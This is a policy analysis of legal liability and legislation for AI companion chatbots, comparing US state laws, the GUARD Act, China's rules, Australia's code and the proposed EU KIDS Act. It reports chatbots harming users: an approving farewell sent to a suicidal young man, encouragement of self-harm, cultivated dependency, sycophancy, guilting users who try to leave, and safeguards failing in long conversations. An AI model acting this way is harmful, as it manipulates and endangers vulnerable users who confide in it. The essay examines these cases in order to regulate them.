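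Design and content are harder to separate for an agent, though. A judge can describe infinite scroll without mentioning any post, but an agent's design appears almost entirely in what it writes. If a character tells a boy that it loves him, his parents can call this the result of a defective design, and the company can call it an expression within the app, which the Garcia ruling left outside product liability. Higher courts haven't settled which description is right. Design claims may therefore overcome Section 230 more easily for agents than for feeds, but face more direct First Amendment objections.

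Causation is the other obstacle. A plaintiff has to show that the product more likely than not contributed substantially to the harm, though it needn't be the only cause. Statistics alone often won't be enough to prove this. Suppose that using a chatbot raised the risk of suicide by 20%. Among 10 million users, about 1,680 would die by suicide in a year instead of 1,400, so the chatbot would account for 280 of the deaths, or 17%. No family could show from these numbers that the chatbot probably contributed to their child's death. Its share would reach half only if it doubled the risk, to 2,800 deaths a year.

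Chat logs can make an individual case much stronger. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes ChatGPT sending Zane Shamblin, 23, an approving farewell on the morning of his death, after he indicated that it was time to end his life. A jury can read such a message and judge whether it mattered. Feeds rarely leave such direct evidence, because a log of a thousand videos doesn't show which ones affected the viewer.

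Some scholars want courts to go further. Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero proposes applying product liability to AI software, according to The Regulatory Review, which would legally require companies to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm to users (a duty of care). SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that California should also treat the features of social media platforms as products. Clare Huntington, a family law scholar, would instead start from the relationship between the user and the AI, because the law already intervenes when one person has too much power over another at home.

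Whichever theory courts adopt, lawsuits will mostly deal with severe harm to people who can prove it. Few lawyers would take a case about feeling slightly less satisfied with one's friends, even if millions of users felt the same way. The man's sister would have an even weaker case, since she may never learn what the app told him about her.

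## How well do laws written for AI relationships fit the harm?

Lawsuits usually come after severe harm, so legislators have also begun to write rules for AI companions in advance. New York's law took effect in November 2025, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills across 37 US states. China and Australia have rules in force, and the European Commission has proposed some.

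Fraser and colleagues compared the New York, Californian and Australian rules and sorted the duties these rules impose into three groups. Some block access or content, for example by keeping children out or stopping a chatbot from encouraging suicide. Others change features of the relationship, such as how human the chatbot seems. The rest hold providers to account through reports, risk assessments or lawsuits.

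### New York, California and ten other states

New York requires companies to tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. Companies must also have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, imposes similar duties. Companies must tell minors that the chatbot is an AI and remind them to take breaks. They must tell adults it is an AI only if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. They must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit material for minors, publish their crisis protocol, and report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. People injured by a violation can sue.

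Hours after signing SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025). It would have banned companion chatbots for children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom objected that such broad restrictions could amount to a total ban on minors using the chatbots.

On 10 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It sets time limits for minors and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). OpenAI supported the law. Chatbot operators will also have to assess risks before release (Associated Press, 2026, *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids*).

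Twelve states now have AI companion laws. New York's, California's and Hawaii's are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to AI and to have a protocol for suicidal users. All but New York's and Rhode Island's add protections for minors, which generally include measures against emotional manipulation and dependency.

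State laws differ in ways that could matter a good deal in practice. Washington forbids chatbots from claiming to any user that they are human, while several other states forbid this only with minors. Oregon requires further intervention, based on clinical best practice, when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the chatbot has referred them to a crisis service. Connecticut bars companies from offering minors a companion if it is reasonably foreseeable that the product is "capable of" certain harmful interactions. This closely resembles the approach Newsom vetoed. Almost any language model can occasionally produce a harmful reply, so a strict reading of "capable" could stop companies from offering minors almost any AI companion.

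The federal GUARD Act would bar minors from AI companions and require companies to verify that every companion user is an adult. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026. By early August the full Senate had not voted on it, according to Hinduja, and the House version still had the original, broader wording. Another Senate committee has advanced four separate child-safety proposals, some of which cover chatbots. These will probably clash with a package that the House has already passed, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

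### China, Australia and the EU

China's Interim Measures took effect on 15 July 2026. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*, they apply to services that offer "continuous emotional interaction" while simulating a person's character and way of talking. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and they need a guardian's consent to offer other such services to children under 14.

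Unlike most of the US rules, many of China's also protect adults. Providers may not induce emotional dependence, pander excessively to users or harm their real relationships. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. Providers must give notice before closing a service, if they can. If a user clearly expresses suicidal intent, the provider must contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. An earlier draft also required a human to take over the conversation in extreme cases, but the final version does not.

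The providers' first response was fairly narrow. The three leading companies removed custom characters but did not change the general-purpose assistants that many people confide in.

Australia's online safety code mostly targets harmful content. Industry drafted the code, and a regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, enforces it with penalties of up to A$49.9 million. Providers must assess the risk that their AI will produce material such as sexual content or instructions for self-harm. If the risk is high, they must check users' ages and restrict access. The code also covers platforms that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face, and requires them to enforce it through their contracts with customers. This could help the code reach small companion apps that a regulator would struggle to find.

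No European Union law yet deals specifically with AI companions, though the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and data protection law may cover some of the risks (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026). The Commission's proposed KIDS Act would change this. According to *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026), Article 14 would require providers to avoid simulating relationships with minors in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, their systems could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations. Social networks could not automatically activate a chatbot for minors or display it prominently.

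When the Commission presented the proposal, its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Her description goes further than Article 14, which allows a friendly chatbot if it is unlikely to make children dependent.

The table applies the scheme of Fraser and colleagues to all five regimes, including the Chinese and European rules, which they did not analyse.

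| Regime | Blocking access or content | Changing the relationship | Holding providers to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Crisis protocol | AI notice at the start and every three hours | Enforcement in court |
| California, with the 2026 law | Crisis protocol; no sexually explicit material for minors | AI notices, break reminders and time limits for minors | Lawsuits, annual reports, risk assessments |
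| China | No virtual partners or relatives for minors; crisis intervention | No inducing dependence or obstructing exit; reminder after two hours | Security assessments, fines, checks by app stores |
| Australia | Age checks or content safeguards, depending on risk | Almost nothing explicit | Risk assessments, annual reports, safety staff, fines |
| EU Article 14 (proposed) | Access for children through parental tools | No designs likely to create dependency; memory off by default | Risk assessment before release and monitoring afterwards |

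Fraser and colleagues argue that good regulation needs all three kinds of duty, and that none of the rules they studied fully combines them. China's rules, as written, come closest. But they also ban content that conflicts with "core socialist values", so a government copying the protections would have to separate them from political censorship.

Most of these laws would do little for the man who has quarrelled with his sister, because he is an adult. In New York, his app would have to remind him that it isn't human, but he already knows that. China's ban on harming users' real relationships is the only rule in the table that clearly describes his problem, although a regulator would still need to find out what the app had told him.

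### When is a chatbot a companion?

Most people who use AI for company or support use general-purpose assistants, so a great deal depends on whether a law covers them.

| Law | What makes a product count | Does ChatGPT count? |
|---|---|---|
| New York | It sustains a relationship and isn't "primarily designed and marketed for" practical tasks | Unclear |
| California's SB 243 | It can meet social needs and isn't "used only for" practical tasks | Probably |
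| Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska | It "simulates human conversation and interaction" | Very likely |
| China | It offers continuous emotional interaction | Unclear for similar assistants |
| Australia | It can generate restricted content | Very likely |
| GUARD Act | It simulates a relationship or emotional interaction, and meets one of two further tests | Probably |
| EU Article 14 | It is a companion or a "general conversational chatbot" | Very likely |

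The New York and Californian laws differ in a few words. Fraser and colleagues point out that nobody could say ChatGPT is "used only for" productivity, but OpenAI could argue that it designed and marketed ChatGPT primarily for that.

A chatbot meets the GUARD Act's first test if it persistently suggests affection for the user or "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". It meets the second if it keeps a persistent character and "holds itself out as a sentient being, fictional character, or social entity". Hinduja objects that an assistant would meet the first test as soon as a teenager typed that she'd had a bad day, and that any assistant with a name, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, would meet the second.

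The second objection seems overstated, because a name alone isn't enough under this wording, and an assistant that consistently describes itself as a computer program might not meet the second test. The first objection is stronger, because a kind reply to a user who describes a bad day is plausibly an "emotional interaction", and whether that conversation happens depends on the user as well as the company.

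Hinduja would require a product to meet both tests, and would also consider what the company built, such as persistent memory or a character presented as a friend. That would exempt homework assistants, but it might also exempt ChatGPT as Adam Raine used it. Hinduja says that Raine's conversations reportedly drifted from homework to confiding over months, and that safeguards that worked early in a session later failed. He concludes that the law should cover what a system does deep into a conversation, but it can't do that if its definition excludes the system.

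How broadly a law should define the chatbots it covers depends on what the law restricts. A rule against begging users to stay would barely affect a homework assistant, which has no need to do so, but a ban on use by minors would deprive them of its help with chemistry. A broad definition therefore makes sense for rules about behaviour and a much narrower one for bans, yet the GUARD Act combines a ban with a broad definition.

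A legal definition can also be too narrow to address the relevant harm. McStay notes in Tech Policy Press that Britain's planned age limit on romantic chatbots might cover only features "specifically designed to enable sexually explicit interaction", although the government's own guidance on AI in schools raises concerns about systems that imply emotions or cultivate personal relationships.

### What would count as emotional dependency?

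Under Article 14, providers must predict whether a design is "likely to create emotional dependencies", but researchers haven't agreed on how to measure dependency. Galissaire reports that 59% of French teenagers who used AI companions spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45% of those who used general-purpose AI. Unwanted use is a reasonable warning sign, but Galissaire rightly cautions that it isn't a diagnosis of addiction. Used alone, this measure would also raise concerns about general-purpose AI.

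The word "likely" is also ambiguous. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking agents produced one extra case of the dependency profile for every 23 users, or about 4%. At that rate, a million users would include more than 40,000 extra cases. These agents would pass if "likely" means that a typical child will probably become dependent, but fail if it means that the design measurably raises the risk. A regulator couldn't apply the trial's numbers directly, because the participants were adults and the profile isn't the same as dependency, but it would still have to choose between the two meanings.

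The second reading fits the purpose of the law better. A provider could give one group of users the agent and another group a version without the feature, follow both for some months, and measure distress at separation, failed attempts to cut down, and time spent with other people. The test would need to cover different ages because, as Roeingh points out, the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

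Roeingh also sees a gap in Article 14 because it doesn't expressly mention training, which can make a model agreeable and human-like even if nobody planned it. The gap may matter less than it seems because the duty covers how the system behaves, so a provider couldn't excuse a clingy chatbot by saying it learned that behavior from users' ratings.

A more serious gap is that micro and small enterprises would be exempt from monitoring their systems after release. In EU law, a small enterprise can have up to 49 employees, and a team of that size could run a popular companion app. Dependency takes time to develop, so monitoring after release is the most likely way to detect it. China's rules require a security assessment when any such service launches, and another when it passes 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. An exemption based on the number of child users would target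 the risk better than one based on the number of employees.

Some behaviour is easier to judge because a tester can check for it in an afternoon, such as whether a chatbot acts upset when a child says goodbye, calls itself irreplaceable or advises the child against talking to a parent. China's rule on leaving covers behaviour of this kind, and the audit by De Freitas and colleagues has already shown how to test for it. Other terms are harder to define. An earlier version of Adam's Law required measures against "overly sycophantic responses", according to a California Legislature analysis, and people will disagree about what is "overly" sycophantic.

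Article 14 could combine the two approaches by banning a short list of tactics and requiring longer studies for everything else. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* welcomes having one framework for companions and general chatbots, but asks for clearer definitions and independent verification. Independent verification is especially important because a provider that chooses its own measure of dependency can choose one that its product passes.

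### Forgetting a quarrel and forgetting a crisis

The limit on memory, in Article 14(1)(b), is one of the proposal's most specific rules, though it has an exception for information that a chatbot needs for safety. Recital 32, which explains the rule, says that persistent memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns.

Some evidence supports the second reason. Memory made some models more sycophantic, though it had little effect on attachment in short trials with adults. A teenager whose agent had stored "her father never listens" might benefit if it forgot this, even if she liked the agent just as much.

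The safety exception would let a chatbot remember that a boy had said he wanted to die. But a remark about giving away a guitar may look harmless until the user mentions suicide a week later, and software can't identify every such remark in advance. To use the exception well, a provider might have to keep and search old conversations, so it would still hold the sensitive information even though the chatbot mostly couldn't use it.

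One compromise would be to store safety notes separately. A detector could save a short record that the boy had expressed suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot would be allowed to use it only to recognize danger and offer help. It would not use the rest of his past conversations in later replies. The provider would need to decide how long to keep the record and how he could correct it, since a misread joke could otherwise lead the chatbot to treat him as suicidal for months.

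Legislators also need to decide when a conversation ends. Some companion apps show a single thread that can run for years. The rule would hardly affect these apps if the whole thread counted as one conversation, but if every evening counted as a new one, a child might have to explain the same problem repeatedly. A time limit, such as a day without messages, would be arbitrary but easy to check.

### Do reminders that it is AI help?

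All twelve US companion laws require disclosure that the chatbot is an AI, which is easy to provide and clearly helps someone who has mistaken a chatbot for a person. But Fraser and colleagues argue that disclosure can't deal with attachment on its own, because people can respond emotionally to a chatbot even when they know what it is. Participants in the Kirk trial knew they were talking to AI, and their separation distress still rose.

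Experiments with labels suggest that disclosure has some effect, though not necessarily a helpful one. In 2024 Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones did, but that people felt less heard when told a reply came from AI. A larger set of studies by Matan Rubin and colleagues in 2025 found that people rated the same AI-written replies as more empathic when they thought a human had written them. Reminders might therefore weaken a bond by taking away some of the comfort, which is a loss for someone with few other sources of it.

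A label may also fail to reduce the most harmful influence. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted advice less when it had an AI label, but the advice swayed their view of a conflict just as much. If the man's app agrees that his sister was to blame, a notice that it is AI probably won't make him more willing to ring her.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study how people use companion chatbots, have argued that reminders could do harm, because telling an isolated person that their only source of support isn't human may make them feel lonelier. This is plausible, but it hasn't been shown in a trial. The label experiments don't settle the question, because they mostly tested single replies from a stranger, while someone who has used Replika for two years already knows what a label would tell them.

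Like time limits, timed reminders miss short daily chats. Someone who chats for 40 minutes every night never sees a reminder set for three hours. China requires a reminder after two hours, and also when a provider notices signs of overdependence. The second requirement reaches the right people, but the reminder probably gives them information they already have.

A notice that says "this is AI" may seem irrelevant to a person who believes the chatbot is conscious, since it doesn't contradict that belief. A more specific message might work better, for example that the chatbot can't see the other side of a quarrel, or that the user could tell a friend about it. States could require companies to test several wordings on randomly chosen users before the law mandates one.

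Fraser and colleagues think that steering people in distress towards a safer relationship is more promising. They describe OpenAI's system for switching a severely distressed user to a less emotive model, and its plans to contact parents or emergency services when necessary. OpenAI says that detecting distress reliably is the hard part. A sudden switch could also feel like abandonment, as the changes to Replika did, so the safer model should at least explain what has happened.

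### Privacy, lost support and adults' choices

Adam's Law requires operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections for minors, according to Eichen and Leong (2026) in *Adam's Law*. Adults lose some privacy under the first option and some freedom under the second. Like Ambrose, Hinduja would rely on an age signal from the device, and would stop companies from collecting identity documents when such a signal is available. In the EU, an official told Euractiv that chatbots could infer users' ages, for example from behaviour. For a companion app, that could mean analysing users' intimate conversations to estimate their age.

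Parental alerts raise a similar problem. Suppose that 10 million minors use a chatbot and 0.15% of them express suicidal thoughts in a given week, the rate OpenAI has reported for its users overall. A detector that found 90% of these cases and wrongly flagged 1% of other users would send about 13,500 correct alerts and nearly 100,000 false ones. Many parents would accept a false alarm to avoid missing a real one. But some teenagers are in danger because of their parents, and others may stop confiding in a chatbot that reports to their parents. The alerts would be safer if a trained person reviewed them first and could contact another adult instead of a parent.

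Parents may not be well placed to supervise these products either. Article 14 would let children under 13 use AI companions through parental tools, but the same proposal would bar them from holding social media accounts. Members of the European Parliament had proposed a minimum age of 16 for companions unless parents agreed, according to the European Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*. In the French survey, 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds used general-purpose AI at least weekly, but parents' answers put the figure at 26%. Only 32% of parents felt they had enough support to guide their children's use of AI. Galissaire concludes that companies should carry the main responsibility.

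Other critics think the law should leave more to families. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects to a separate federal bill for this reason in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026). This concern is compatible with Galissaire's, because a law could forbid chatbots from manipulating children and still let parents decide whether a 15-year-old may use one.

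Bans can also remove support that people value. Hinduja and Patchin found that 60% of teenagers who used conversational AI turned to it for friendship and 49% for emotional support. Hinduja expects some who lost access to move to offshore services or to models on their own devices, where nobody would be required to notice a crisis. Fraser and colleagues are less worried because the rules they studied still allow safer systems, but they want companies to introduce restrictions gradually and with notice. Teenagers who are already attached may also need help from a person.

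The strongest objection to restricting adults' relationships with AI is that companies and regulators shouldn't decide which relationships are good for them. Fraser and colleagues stress that most people who bond with a chatbot aren't socially deficient, and that chatbots often complement human relationships. A widow who enjoys talking to a romantic character each evening may understand exactly what it is. Her choice is a good reason not to ban the character, but it doesn't justify designing the character to make her feel guilty when she tries to leave, because that interferes with her choice to stop.

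### A duty of care, recalls and family law

All of these laws list particular risks, but companies may find harmful tactics that nobody thought to list. Fraser and colleagues therefore propose a general duty of care, which companies couldn't satisfy just by complying with a checklist. It would also require providers to act in users' best interests. Their main argument, which concerns power, is that the law often expects more of those who profit from other people's reliance, such as trustees and employers, and that companion companies profit from the most personal kind of reliance.

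Such a duty would cover a user's drift from homework help to confiding in an agent, without needing a perfect definition of "companion". It could also apply to a company that noticed rising distress in its own data and did nothing. Its weakness is that companies can't be sure what it requires. Fraser and colleagues recall that Britain first aimed for a broad duty of care for online platforms, then turned it into fairly specific rules under pressure for clarity. Companies that fear open-ended liability may also make their agents cold or stop them from discussing suicide at all, which could hurt people who need to talk about it. And if "best interests" overrode what adults want, the duty could easily become paternalistic. Legislators could reduce these risks by limiting the duty toward adults to preventing serious harm and manipulation.

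Gaia Bernstein's recall model differs from a duty of care mainly in who bears the risk while the evidence is incomplete. A duty of care lets children keep using the product while courts and researchers work out its effects. A recall removes the product during that time, so the company loses sales and children lose whatever benefit they got from it.

Recalls make the most sense for severe and fairly common failures, such as a chatbot that encourages self-harm in ordinary tests. They make less sense for rare or gradual harm. To show with 95% confidence that an agent seriously harms fewer than 1 in 10,000 children, a company would need about 30,000 children to use it without one such case. The company could hardly do that during a recall, so a regulator would have to accept weaker evidence or allow a supervised trial. A recall would also end many relationships on the same day, as Replika's changes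 did in 2023, so attached users might need a gradual exit.

Clare Huntington would draw on family law, which sets minimum ages for marriage, can protect someone from a controlling partner, and regulates how a marriage ends. It generally leaves adults free to choose their own partners, even when their friends disapprove. The same approach would support age limits on romantic AI characters and rules against AI companions isolating users or punishing them for leaving, without requiring anyone to prove that the relationship itself is bad.

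The analogy with family law is limited in an important way because an AI companion, unlike a controlling husband, has no interests of its own. The company that controls it can change its character overnight for millions of users. A court can order a husband to stay away, but here family law would have to apply to a company that users don't see as a party to the relationship. The analogy is most useful for regulating how these relationships end, which most current laws neglect. China already requires providers to let users leave and to give notice before a service closes. Other countries could adopt both rules for adults as well as children, and add a right for users to take their conversations elsewhere.
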